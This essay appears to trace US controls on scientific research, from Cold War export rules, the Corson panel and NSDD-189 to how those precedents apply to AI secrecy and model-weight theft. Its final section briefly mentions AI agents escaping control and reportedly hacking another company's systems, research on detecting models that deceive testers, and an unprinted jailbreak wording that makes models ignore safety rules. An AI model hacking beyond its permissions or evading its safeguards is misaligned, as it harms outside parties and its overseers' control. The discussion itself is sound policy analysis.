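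Brady answered with the example of a student of fuel-air explosives, probably Sergei Gubin, whom critics of the exchanges also cited. He called the student East European and said he had continued the work at home. Three months later, the CIA paper described a Soviet scientist who had "almost certainly" done the same. Officials kept citing the same case even though they disagreed on its details, which suggests they had few others as good.

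The largest intervention in a scientific meeting came in August 1982, shortly before an optics conference in San Diego. The Defense Department objected to unclassified papers that it had not cleared for release, many of them on research it had paid for. Authors withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers, so American scientists could not hear them any more than foreign scientists could.

In 1985 the presidents of 12 scientific and engineering societies told Weinberger that they would not sponsor meetings closed to foreigners. William Carey of the American Association for the Advancement of Science told Congress the following summer that officials had held back hundreds of papers, and that some of the best scientists were refusing to discuss their work at conferences. *Controls on Sensitive Research* (1986) reports his account and describes an Energy Department campaign to make its scientists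 more careful. One official said the department was trying to put "the fear of God" into some of them. Many did not realize that their unclassified work touched on a militarily critical technology, and the list of those technologies was itself classified.

The 1985 paper gave officials some reason to worry about conferences. The Soviets had identified at least 35 as possible sources, and they found an international radar conference especially useful. But they put the savings from the most useful conferences at about 100 man-years, roughly a thousandth of what the American analysts calculated for the armor and aviation industries alone. The comparison is crude because some man-years matter more than others, but it suggests that controls on conferences addressed a very small part of the problem.

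### The 1987 study of what controls cost

By the mid-1980s, American companies were complaining that they were losing business because of export controls. The National Academies appointed a panel to look for a better balance between military security, the economy and technical progress. General Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, led the panel. Its members included Inman, whose warnings had helped bring about the stricter controls.

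The panel's 1987 report found that the controls had not significantly improved national security. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, which drew on a draft of the report, the controls cost the United States about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985, or $17.1 billion in total when the effects on other businesses were included.

William Finan, an economic consultant, made the estimate by adding up several kinds of cost, including lost sales and the expense of handling licenses. He relied partly on a survey of companies. Much of the loss came from customers in friendly countries. European companies told the panel they were switching to other suppliers because American licenses caused delays and because they no longer considered the United States a reliable source.

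The larger figure assumes that every dollar of direct loss cost the rest of the economy another 84 cents. This is a short-run estimate, and the loss would shrink as workers found other jobs. Finan also could not simply compare exports of controlled products with exports of other products because, as the National Academies noted, the categories on the government's control list did not match those in its export statistics. He had to rely on companies' own judgments of which sales they had lost because of controls, and the companies had a reason to guess high.

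Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who led the Pentagon's case for strict controls, made a similar objection. He called the report "comments by a group of largely interested parties", noting that officers of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric had served on the panel, and said the report contained many unproven assertions. His objection has some force, but the panel also included former defense officials such as Inman and Melvin Laird, who had been secretary of defense. The Pentagon had also followed the Bucy report's advice, even though business executives held most of the seats on its subcommittees. One of them, Herbert Dwight of the laser company Spectra-Physics, also served on the National Academies panel.

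The Pentagon estimated that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology that controls denied it, and that the United States would then have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defense to keep up. Finan's $9.3 billion falls within that range, so even on the Pentagon's figures the controls might have cost about as much as they saved. The Pentagon also assumed that every dollar the Soviets saved would cost the United States $14.60. The panel doubted the estimates, and the Defense Department declined to give it the data behind them.

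## The Corson report and the fundamental research directive

The 1987 study was the National Academies' second attempt in five years to weigh the benefits of technology controls against their drawbacks. The first, on scientific communication, had a more lasting effect on universities. It began in March 1982, when senior officials such as Frank Carlucci were accusing the Soviets of exploiting American openness and scientists feared that new controls would damage their work. The Academies and the Defense Department agreed that a panel should study the question, and Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired it.

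### The panel and its secret briefings

The Defense Department helped pay for the study, along with the National Science Foundation, three scientific societies and the National Academy of Sciences. Twelve of the panel's 19 members came from universities, and most of the others were business executives. Several had also held senior posts in national security, including Samuel Phillips, a former director of the NSA, and William Perry, a former head of research at the Pentagon. Their agreement made it harder to dismiss the conclusions as universities defending their own interests, though a panel with more intelligence officers might have weighed the risks differently.

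According to the National Academies, the panel was to choose two or three fields with the Defense Department and examine them closely. The suggested fields were cryptology, very fast integrated circuits and artificial intelligence. The panel published a case study of cryptography and used microelectronics as its main example of research that might need limits. It did not discuss artificial intelligence in its general conclusions.

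Members who lacked security clearances received them for the study. Intelligence officials briefed the whole panel three times at the secret level. Six members with the highest clearances met with the officials twice more, in May and June, and wrote a classified memorandum, of which the panel published an unclassified version. The panel checked the intelligence officials' claims much better than the designers of the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, who had accepted the agency's claims without seeing the evidence.

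### How much leaked through universities

The panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, some of it damaging to national security, but that universities and open scientific communication were responsible for "very little" of the problem. None of the serious losses that the intelligence agencies had documented came directly from open communication. Equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale through third countries had all done more harm.

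The panel called the evidence "incomplete and anecdotal", and its six cleared members explained why in their memorandum. The agencies had concentrated on finding the largest leaks and had not looked specifically at open communication. An interagency committee on technology transfer was assigned to study the problem only in late 1981, and it had not yet sorted its cases by source. The members compared finding university losses to looking for a needle in a haystack. The lack of known cases therefore partly reflects where the agencies had looked.

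The losses may also have been small because the government was already screening visitors. Since the mid-1950s an interagency group called the Committee on Exchange, or COMEX, had advised on proposed visits from Communist countries. It formally reviewed only about 7 percent of the programs it screened and judged that about a third of those, or roughly 2 percent of the total, posed significant problems. Usually the government asked for changes to the visitor's program or itinerary, and the visit went ahead. The six members partly credited this screening for the limited losses. If they were right, light controls seem to have worked fairly well, but that doesn't show that universities would have been safe with none.

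Some of the evidence against visitors was weak too. Intelligence officials had found it suspicious when visitors spent long hours in the library or were not totally dedicated to their official project. The National Academies memorandum said that by this standard most American researchers would look suspicious on their own campuses. It also criticized some researchers for filing reports on foreign visitors late or not at all, even when a government contract required the reports.

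The panel had another reason to think open research posed little immediate danger. Secrecy and compartmentalization separated Soviet scientists, the people most likely to understand an American paper, from the designers of Soviet weapons. The panel cited Alexander's *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (1982), a Rand study written for it, on this point. The Soviet Union employed perhaps 100,000 people to sort and distribute unclassified technical material from abroad, but the six members doubted that this was an effective way to get the material into weapons.

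The Soviet documents that Washington described in 1985 supported the panel's main finding, and the people who wrote them had no reason to defend American universities. But the documents also suggest that Soviet industry absorbed foreign technology better than the panel had thought.

### Why the security agencies expected more leakage

The intelligence agencies accepted that universities had leaked little so far but thought they would leak more in future. They gave the panel three reasons:

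- The Soviets had put more effort since the 1970s into acquiring new technologies as they emerged from research.
- American universities were doing more work in such areas, especially on manufacturing processes.
- As the government closed other routes, Soviet collectors would turn to the universities.

The panel replied that it was too early to draw conclusions. Basic science would help the Soviet military only in the long run, and by then the Soviets could probably get it from another country. The other routes also remained largely open.

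This reply is reasonable for basic science but much weaker for manufacturing know-how, and the panel acknowledged the difference. Laboratories often built their own experimental equipment, and a company might use nearly the same equipment in production. Universities were also seeking more money from industry, which drew them closer to engineering and product design. The panel particularly worried about research that produced a "recipe", a series of practical steps for turning a scientific principle into a product.

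### Security by accomplishment

The panel thought the United States could usually protect itself better by staying ahead than by hiding what it knew, a strategy it called "security by accomplishment". A rough formula shows what this argument depends on:

American lead = American progress per year × number of years the Soviets are behind

Suppose that under open publication American technology advances by 10 units a year and the Soviets are five years behind, so the American lead is 50 units. If secrecy puts the Soviets six years behind but slows American progress to 8 units a year, the lead shrinks to 48. If it slows progress only to 9 units, the lead grows to 54. Secrecy is therefore worthwhile only if it increases the rival's lag by a larger proportion than it slows progress in the country that imposes it.

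The panel had reasons to expect little benefit from secrecy. The United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of technology, so American controls would block only one of many ways for other countries to get it. Those countries would eventually make the same discoveries themselves, and knowing that something worked would encourage them to try. Under secrecy, American scientists would also catch fewer of one another's errors. The best researchers and students might avoid restricted fields, which would hurt the areas most relevant to defense.

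The report's main historical example was the transistor. The panel said that the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s had greatly stimulated the American electronics and computer industries and led to their superiority. This is plausible, but foreign engineers could use the same information, and the panel did not estimate how the industries would have developed under tighter control.

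The argument also depends on American industry being able to absorb new technology faster than Soviet industry could. The panel believed it could, and that this would keep the United States ahead even if both countries could read the same papers. But the panel noted a counterargument it had not been able to examine, that the Soviets redesigned their weapons more often and so might have earlier opportunities to use a new discovery. If that advantage was large enough, open publication would have been riskier than the panel thought.

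The National Academies did not apply this strategy to everything. Some secrets were plainly worth keeping, such as the features of a weapon that an enemy would need to know to defend against it. Openness also had benefits unrelated to military strength, including protecting free speech and meeting the public's need for information in a democracy.

### The four criteria

The panel recommended leaving all university research unrestricted, whether basic or applied, unless it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

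1. The technology is developing rapidly, and basic discoveries quickly lead to applications.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves methods of production.
3. Acquiring it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage.
4. The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

Restrictions were rare because research had to meet all four criteria. The science behind aircraft design had obvious military uses, but the panel thought it was too mature and slow-moving for one result to give the Soviets much of an advantage soon. Research on monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies made in a laboratory, was moving fast, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance.

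The fourth criterion was especially demanding. If a laboratory in a friendly country with weaker controls could supply the same technology, an American university would be free to publish. The criterion prevented restrictions that would hurt American researchers without keeping anything from the Soviets. To apply it, officials needed to know the state of research abroad, and the panel urged the government to build up that expertise.

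The report used the four criteria and a further question about military products to sort research into three categories. The largest category by far was research with no restrictions. The second was government-supported work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time, which the report said officials should consider classifying. The third was a small "gray area" between these two, made up of research that met all four criteria but did not justify classification.

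For the gray area, the panel proposed written agreements between the government and the university, with at most two kinds of restriction. The first would bar citizens of designated countries from working directly on a government-supported project, though they could still enter the university's buildings and attend its courses. The government could ask the university to report their attempts to join the project, but could not require it to watch them.

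The second was a review of manuscripts. The author would send a paper to the publisher and the government's contract officer at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to ask for changes. The author and the university could refuse, and the agency could then stop the paper only if it could lawfully classify the work.

When the terms were written into a contract, researchers knew about them before they started. The panel did not want the government to use either set of export rules, ITAR or EAR, for gray areas in government-funded university research. It also wanted the government to regularly count the restrictions it imposed, so that officials could see whether the exceptions were becoming more common.

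### Integrated-circuit research under the criteria

The panel gave integrated circuits as its example of a possible gray area. A university laboratory might, for instance, use government money to develop a better way of etching very fine circuits into silicon.

The work meets the first criterion because microelectronics was developing rapidly and companies could soon use such a process. It meets the second because circuits are dual-use and the work concerns a production method. A paper on the general physics of silicon would probably fail this test, so the laboratory could publish it without restrictions.

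The third criterion is harder to judge, because an official would have to know which equipment the Soviet bloc had and how well its engineers could use it. By 1982 the bloc had acquired hundreds of pieces of Western equipment for making circuits. With the right machines, Soviet engineers might be able to use the new process quickly. But they would gain little if the machines they already had worked nearly as well.

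If the process would help the Soviets considerably, officials would then have to check whether a laboratory in a country outside CoCom, such as Sweden or Switzerland, had a similar one. If it did and that country's controls were weaker, the American work would stay unrestricted. Otherwise the process would meet all four criteria.

If the etching process was likely to go into a weapon soon, the government should consider classifying it. Many universities would then refuse the project or move it off campus. If its military use was less direct, the process would fall into the gray area. A visiting scientist from a designated country could take the university's course on microelectronics but could not join the etching project. When the team wrote a paper, the contract officer might ask it to leave out the temperatures and chemical mixtures that made the process work.

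The ban on participation would probably do more than the review in this case, because the panel thought the danger came from a visitor's long involvement in a project, not from a brief look at the equipment.

The example also shows how much the criteria left to judgment. Words such as "short", "significant" and "near-term" have no fixed meaning, so a university and an intelligence agency could apply the same criteria to the same process and disagree. The criteria did, however, limit the disagreement to a narrow set of questions.

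### What else the panel recommended

Several recommendations dealt with rules that covered much more than universities. The panel thought any unclassified information available inside the United States should be exempt from individual export licenses, because in practice foreigners could get it too. It also wanted the government to drastically shorten its list of militarily critical technologies, which ran to about 700 pages and was partly classified.

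The Corson report recommended tighter restrictions on exchanges with the Soviet Union than its general support for openness might suggest. It recommended that the host side choose at least half of the visitors in the academies' program, and that formal agreements exclude all militarily sensitive fields from the exchange of students and young faculty. These changes would have answered two of the critics' main complaints.

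One member, Harold Shapiro of the University of Michigan, agreed with all the recommendations but pointed out that the panel had taken American defense policy for granted, including the general use of classification. The panel had asked only how to apply secrecy sensibly within that policy.

### From the report to the directive

The Corson report did not end the dispute. A little over two years later, a Harvard report complained that agencies were adding secrecy rules before the government had agreed on a policy. The Harvard Crimson published its opening as *The introduction to the Shattuck Report on government restrictions on academic research*. The Harvard report cited National Academy of Sciences staff who said officials were also stretching their existing powers. Several agencies now required prepublication review, sometimes in fields that the report said had nothing to do with national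 security. Harvard had a stake in the dispute, but the Defense Department was also restricting unclassified papers at scientific meetings in these years.

The Pentagon changed its formal position during 1984. It had been considering rules that would let it hold back unclassified papers on sensitive subjects, but leading universities objected that they could not accept research on those terms. In October its head of research, Richard DeLauer, announced that the Pentagon would generally use only classification to control the fundamental research it funded at universities.

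The White House science office spent about two years seeking a government-wide policy, and the National Security Council brought the different sides together. Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, described this in AIP's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a column in the November 1985 issue of *Physics Today*. He credited Corson's panel, which he had briefed, and Richard Perle of the Pentagon. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), dated 21 September 1985, and the White House (1985) announced it on 27 September.

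### What NSDD-189 says

The directive is about a page long. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists usually publish and share widely. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments usually restrict.

This definition depends on how scientists usually treat the results, not on how dangerous the results might be, and it covers applied research as well as basic. If a university laboratory agrees to let a sponsor decide whether it may publish, the work starts to look like proprietary research, and the university may lose the protection.

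The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires controlling information from federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it. Agencies must decide whether to classify a project before awarding the money, and periodically review their grants and contracts afterwards. They may not restrict how scientists carry out or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

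Deciding on classification before the award lets a university turn down secret work before it has hired people and enrolled students. But an agency often cannot predict what basic research will find, as the NSA had learned from the grant that led to RSA. The periodic reviews partly address this problem, although classifying a project halfway through would cause the disruption that an early decision was meant to prevent.

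The directive mentions the Corson report and accepts its main finding, but its policy differs from the panel's. It calls universities a "small but significant" target of Soviet-bloc intelligence and repeats what the security agencies had told the panel, that the problem could grow as universities, government and industry work more closely together.

| Kind of research or control | Corson panel, 1982 | NSDD-189, 1985 |
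|---|---|---|
| Most university research | No restrictions | No restrictions |
| Work that needs strict secrecy | Consider classification | Classify, preferably before the award |
| Sensitive but unclassified work | Limits on foreign participants and a 60-day review | No restrictions, except under statutes |
| Export controls on government-funded university research | Not for gray areas | Allowed where statutes provide for them |

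The directive therefore dropped the gray area. Under its main rule, the agency funding the etching project would have to classify the work or leave it unrestricted, and could not require a 60-day review. This rule is simpler and gives researchers more freedom. It also removes a milder option, so a worried official might classify a project that the panel would have handled by discussing a few details.

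The directive's main rule, which limits what agencies may do, covers only federally funded research. Branscomb argued that in principle the policy also protected open, nonproprietary research in company laboratories, because the definition of fundamental research does not mention where the research is done. His reading fits that definition and the directive's general statement about fundamental research, but the main rule does not cover company research done without federal money.

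### The exception for statutes

The exception at the end of the directive still allowed export controls. Branscomb called it a "second, more subtle" way for agencies to impose restraints, the first being classification. Congress had passed laws that let the government control some unclassified information, including the laws behind ITAR and EAR. Branscomb thought the National Security Council had a duty to make sure new export rules followed the President's policy.

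Other critics were more suspicious. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the exception as a loophole that the administration could use to take back control. It pointed to a memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive. The memorandum stressed that agencies kept their legal powers over unclassified information, but it did not mention the need for openness or for caution in using those powers.

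The directive needed an exception like this because a president cannot cancel an act of Congress with a policy. But the administration wrote the detailed export regulations under those acts and could have told its agencies to make them consistent with the directive. The critics were right that the memorandum sent a different message.

How much protection scientists got therefore depended on the export rules. The Commerce Department was already rewriting the research section of its rules when the directive came out. A task force assembled by the White House science office had supplied most of the draft, and Branscomb thought the draft was meant to follow the spirit of NSDD-189. Commerce adopted the directive's idea, and its rules exempt technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it.

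The State Department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), were more restrictive. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, explained in *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001) that ITAR exempted published data from fundamental research but could still cover the equipment and methods used to produce it. A university might be free to publish measurements from a research satellite but still need a license before a foreign student could help build the instrument that made them.

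This mattered much more once Congress moved all satellites, including scientific ones, from the Commerce Department's rules to ITAR. According to COGR, professors whose work involved satellites began declining invitations to speak abroad and refusing visits from foreign colleagues. NASA contracts for unclassified studies of propulsion and turbulence started to limit who could take part. COGR gave no count of these cases, and it was campaigning for a change in the rules. Still, its examples show how controls on equipment can restrict research even when nobody censors a paper.

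COGR also claimed that the directive had excluded university research from export controls. This overstates the directive, which keeps statutory controls. COGR's argument that the State Department should align its definition with the President's was better.

### The reaffirmations of 2001 and 2010

COGR noted in February 2001 that nobody had revoked NSDD-189, and it wanted the new administration to reaffirm the directive. That November, Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, wrote that the directive would remain in effect while the administration reviewed its export controls. Her letter confirmed the policy but could not change ITAR's definition.

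The letter came less than two months after the 11 September attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2003) reported that recent papers that terrorists might use had raised new doubts among some policymakers. It discussed prepublication review of "sensitive but unclassified" results, which was close to the gray area that the directive had dropped. The Corson panel had written its criteria for a different kind of adversary, a rival with a large weapons industry. Its reassurance about slow absorption did not necessarily apply to a small group, which might be unable to use most advanced technology but still do great harm with a single method.

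The Pentagon repeated the policy in 2008 and again in May 2010, in a memorandum by Ashton Carter, the under secretary of defense responsible for buying weapons. Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, found it unclear why another memorandum was necessary. It was probably needed because some officials were not following the earlier one.

Carter's memorandum was stronger than the directive because it told program managers not to set up or run unclassified fundamental research in ways that would bring it under export controls, or that would restrict publication or the involvement of foreign researchers. In the satellite case, this would mean designing the project so that a foreign student could take part without a license. The memorandum was also weaker, because it allowed exceptions required by regulations and executive orders as well as by statutes. The President can issue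 an executive order without Congress, so this wording gave a later administration more room to add restrictions.

### Whether the directive still stands in 2026

NSDD-189 is probably still in force in October 2026. No public announcement has revoked or replaced it, and a directive of this kind does not lapse when a president leaves office. But the evidence that it remains in force is weaker than it was in 2001 or 2010, because recent policy announcements have emphasized protecting research from foreign governments and given less attention to keeping it open.

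The change goes back at least to January 2021, when President Trump signed a memorandum meant to stop adversarial governments from exploiting American research. At the start of 2026 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, announced further measures to protect the research it funds from foreign influence and theft of intellectual property (*The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2026) welcomed the measures and described security and innovation as equal foundations of national defense. This wording gives security more prominence than it had in the 1985 directive, which made openness the general rule and control the exception.

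In August the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) said that efforts to protect sensitive technology must not unduly slow innovation. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) quotes a similar call for approaches that "protect without inhibiting" research. But the strategy also asks for automated security vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, according to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*. ThePrint's *US' new science strategy tightens China-linked research ties at universities* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has ordered 30 universities, including Harvard and MIT, to audit their partnerships linked to China.

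These measures mostly concern who pays for research and who takes part in it. A scientist could comply with them and still publish everything, so in that sense they are compatible with NSDD-189. But the directive also forbids restrictions on how scientists carry out unclassified research, and continuous monitoring could become such a restriction if it led agencies to exclude particular people or partners. The Corson panel accepted limits on foreign participants only in the few fields that met all four of its criteria, whereas checks on a scientist's foreign ties can apply in any field, however little military use it has.

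Congress may settle part of the question. A Senate defense bill, which has not become law, would write the Pentagon's research security program into statute and extend an existing limit on funds for some fundamental research, according to BillSponsor. If it does become law, any restrictions it contains would fall under the directive's exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes", so agencies could impose them with NSDD-189 still in force.

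## How far the precedents apply to AI

NSDD-189 protects research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Much of the most advanced AI research does not fit that description, because private companies do it and keep their best methods as trade secrets. Writers have still looked to nuclear precedents for lessons about governing AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so, and she lists the usual objections to the comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. It is digital and hard to detect, companies play a large part in developing it, experts disagree about its dangers, and it is changing fast. Hatz answers that such differences can make the comparison more useful, because they can show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Her reply is fair, but it requires someone to check each lesson against the facts of both cases.

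### How fast secrets leak

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) cites Soviet spying to argue that even if an AI developer raised its security to the level of Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He uses this to argue against making an AI more powerful first and working on safety just before it reaches general intelligence. That plan needs a long lead over competitors, but with leaks this fast, Ord says, rivals would be close behind and there would be almost no time left for safety. He concludes that developers need to do the safety work all along.

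The history mostly supports Ord's figures. British scientists summarized their research in the Maud Report in July 1941, and a spy sent Moscow a summary of it in September. American chemists isolated plutonium in early 1941, and the Soviets learned from spies in March 1943 that it could be used in a bomb. That delay was about two years, or nearly three if counted from May 1940, when the Americans worked out the idea. Ord's list includes only secrets that the Soviets obtained, so it cannot show how long other secrets lasted.

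Ord himself raises the main objection, which is that only the Soviets spied this successfully, and they had large networks abroad and many Communist sympathizers to recruit. He replies that other convictions, such as a belief that technology should be open, could also lead people to leak, but he presents this as a guess.

Recent cases show that people try to steal AI secrets. Mint's *AI national security threat* mentions a former Google engineer's conviction in January 2026 for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In early October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The charge is not yet proven. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force,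 cited the case as a sign of how far people will go. He did not say a foreign state was behind it.

A leak also does less harm if the rival cannot use it. The Soviets had Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb for four years before they tested one. Some countries missed results that were already in print. Soviet physicists published the properties of graphite in an American journal in 1940, but Ord found no sign that the countries most in need of this information noticed it.

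The American lead therefore lasted longer than the secrets did. An AI developer's lead might also outlast its secrets if its rivals lack the computers or the skill to copy what they learn. Ord's advice still holds, because starting safety research early is useful whether the lead is long or short.

### Secrecy and bad decisions

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. It argues that secrecy made the government's own decisions worse. General Groves could dismiss his critics because they did not know what he knew. Late in the war, Vannevar Bush, the chemist James Conant and Leo Szilard all thought the Soviets could get good uranium ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, but compartmentalization kept them from making their case. Groves persuaded President Truman that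 the American monopoly would last a long time.

Secrecy also confused the military. In January 1946 a planning committee chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed it would need 98 atomic bombs, plus 98 in reserve. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year.

Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy also damaged trust. In February 1946, reports of Soviet spies alarmed a public that knew few of the facts and strengthened the officials who had access to secrets. Public support for international cooperation on the bomb fell. Secrecy may also have added to the distrust between Washington and Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about extending this lesson to other technologies, and their abstract says only that secrecy is likely to play an important, "and perhaps harmful", role.

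Much of the harm they describe came from hiding facts from Americans who needed them. Officials could have told the war planners how many bombs there were without telling Stalin, who might have grown bolder if he had known. The argument therefore counts mainly against compartmentalization inside a government or company, and much less against keeping a design from a rival.

The damage to trust is harder to repair this way, because giving more Americans access doesn't reassure a foreign government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible future in which countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. These threats work only if governments can see how far their rivals have got. Security would have to be good enough to keep the technology from terrorists but too weak to keep out a rival government. If security were perfect,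 each side might assume the worst about the other.

### The Atomic Energy Act as a model

Other writers think AI policy could borrow from nuclear secrecy. Mark and Scher consider a law that would let agencies classify dangerous AI research even if a private company had paid for it, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. The law would aim to keep the research from malicious groups and rival governments. Their premise is that the act helped to contain nuclear weapons. They point out that only nine countries have them and that there are no widely publicized reports of a non-state group having one, but they concede that the act's success "may be indirect".

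The shortage of bomb material explains the same facts at least as well. By Ord's breakdown of the bomb's cost, Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made enriched uranium and plutonium, took about 80 percent of the money, while Los Alamos and other research took about 8 percent. A terrorist group with a perfect bomb design would still lack the material to build it. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI has much lower physical barriers and that enforcing secrecy would be extremely difficult. Because physical controls would help less, a law on AI research would have to do more than the Atomic Energy Act did to stop the technology from spreading.

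Officials would also have to decide which facts were worth keeping secret. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin on how Groves and his opponents disagreed about this in the late 1940s. Groves cared most about the most technical and advanced secrets, which helps explain why he released so much else despite his concern for security. For AI, the equivalent of those secrets might be the exact settings of a training run.

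Ord thinks one of the most important nuclear secrets was that a bomb was feasible. AI companies reveal the same kind of fact whenever they advertise what a new model can do, and a rule about research papers would not stop them from doing so.

### How AI differs from the bomb and from cryptography

Several practical differences affect how well these lessons apply to AI. The table's figures for the number of atomic scientists and the time taken to build the bomb come from Ord.

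| | Atomic bomb, 1940s | Public cryptography, around 1980 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the research | A government project | The NSA, with universities catching up | Private companies |
| Number of researchers | 6,000 to 10,000 scientists in the American project | A few dozen outside government | Many thousands, in many countries |
| What a thief can copy | Designs, but not the bomb material | The whole method | The whole model, but not the know-how |
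| What holds back a rival | Uranium and factories | Very little | Advanced chips and skilled people |
| Time from discovery to use | 6.5 years | Several years | Often months |

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares stealing weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison fits in one way, because someone who steals weights gets the result of a very expensive training run for almost nothing, whereas Fuchs could hand over a description of the bomb but not the plutonium.

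Someone who steals a model does not learn how to train the next one, and the stolen model falls behind when the company replaces it. Engineers who have done a large training run have that know-how, and they take it with them when they change jobs. Aschenbrenner wants companies to protect their algorithmic secrets as well as their models, and he considers protecting the secrets even more urgent.

Private ownership makes model weights harder to protect. The Army could put Los Alamos on an isolated site and control who lived there. An AI company sells access to its models, so it has to keep the weights on computers that serve customers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, which also starts from Los Alamos, argues that protecting them from foreign adversaries would take "a level of security never seen before". Barnett and Scher treat it as an open question how companies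 could achieve strong security and how the government could help them.

A shortage of computing power may hold rivals back somewhat as a shortage of uranium did. Ord reports that uranium the Soviets took from Germany got their first plutonium reactor running about a year sooner, so a missing material can matter as much as a missing idea. He also thinks the West could not have controlled uranium in the long run, because low-grade ore is common. Chips are much harder to make than ore is to find, but a rival can learn to make them or have them smuggled in, as Richard Mueller smuggled computers for the Soviet Union. A rival that steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model but still needs chips to run it, and with few chips can run only a few copies.

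Secrets lose their value sooner in a fast-moving field. The government took up to eight years after the war to declassify its basic atomic science, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Keeping a method secret for six months could therefore give a company a real advantage. A year-long review would often finish after the result had stopped mattering.

### Two kinds of AI research under the Corson criteria

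The Corson panel's four criteria for restricting university research give different answers for different kinds of AI research.

Suppose a university group discovers a training method that gets twice as much out of each chip. A rough formula shows what is at stake:

effective computing power = number of chips × results per chip

If American developers have four times as many chips as Chinese developers, and only they have a new method that doubles what each chip can do, their advantage grows from 4:1 to 8:1. If the group that found the method publishes it, both sides double their results and the advantage returns to 4:1. But Chinese developers can then do with their existing chips what used to take twice as many, so publication also weakens any limit on selling them chips.

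The method meets the criterion that the field be moving fast, and it is a dual-use production method. It is less clear whether it would soon give a rival a military advantage, because a general gain in efficiency helps a translation service as much as a weapons laboratory. Cyberattacks are the clearest case of such an advantage, since a government could use a more capable model for them almost immediately.

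The answer then depends on whether a rival could get the method elsewhere, which depends on how far behind other developers are. Mint's article gives some evidence. In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell reportedly held emergency briefings for bank executives about the cybersecurity risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. By October, the security firm Irregular had reported that a model from the Chinese company Z.AI had carried out complex cyberattacks in controlled simulations.

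This suggests that Chinese developers may be months rather than years behind, at least in cyberattacks. The two reports do not establish an exact lag, because they describe different tests and because success in a simulation does not show that Z.AI's model is as capable as Mythos.

The panel was thinking of friendly countries that might leak a technology to the Soviet Union. In AI, the rival may be close to discovering the method on its own. Restricting an American paper would then delay the rival only a little, and would also slow other American researchers. Open-weight models further weaken the case for restriction, because a rival that can download a model nearly as good as the best gains less from learning how to train one.

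An ordinary improvement in training would therefore probably fail the criteria and stay unrestricted. A breakthrough that no foreign group was close to making might meet all of them. But a company is more likely than a university to make such a breakthrough. It would usually keep the method secret for commercial reasons, so the government would need to worry about theft rather than publication.

Now suppose the group finds a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving the people who test it. The field is moving just as fast, but the finding has no direct military use, though an army might value a model it could trust. It would be hard to show that the United States loses when a rival's models behave more safely. One country's safety failures can harm another, because agents that escape control can attack computers outside their developer's network. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its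 AI agents had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company.

| Criterion | More efficient training method | Way to detect deception |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-moving field | Yes | Yes |
| Direct military use, or dual-use production method | Yes | Doubtful |
| Significant military gain for a rival soon | Possible | Unlikely |
| No source abroad with weaker controls | Usually not met | Usually not met |
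| Likely outcome | Publish, except for a rare breakthrough | Publish |

Some safety findings are more dangerous to publish. A researcher might discover wording that makes many models ignore their safety rules. Publishing it would help criminals more than a rival government, which could train a model without such rules. The panel's criteria concern only rival states, so they would leave the finding unrestricted. A short delay in publication would still make sense if it gave companies time to fix their models, though nobody could fix copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

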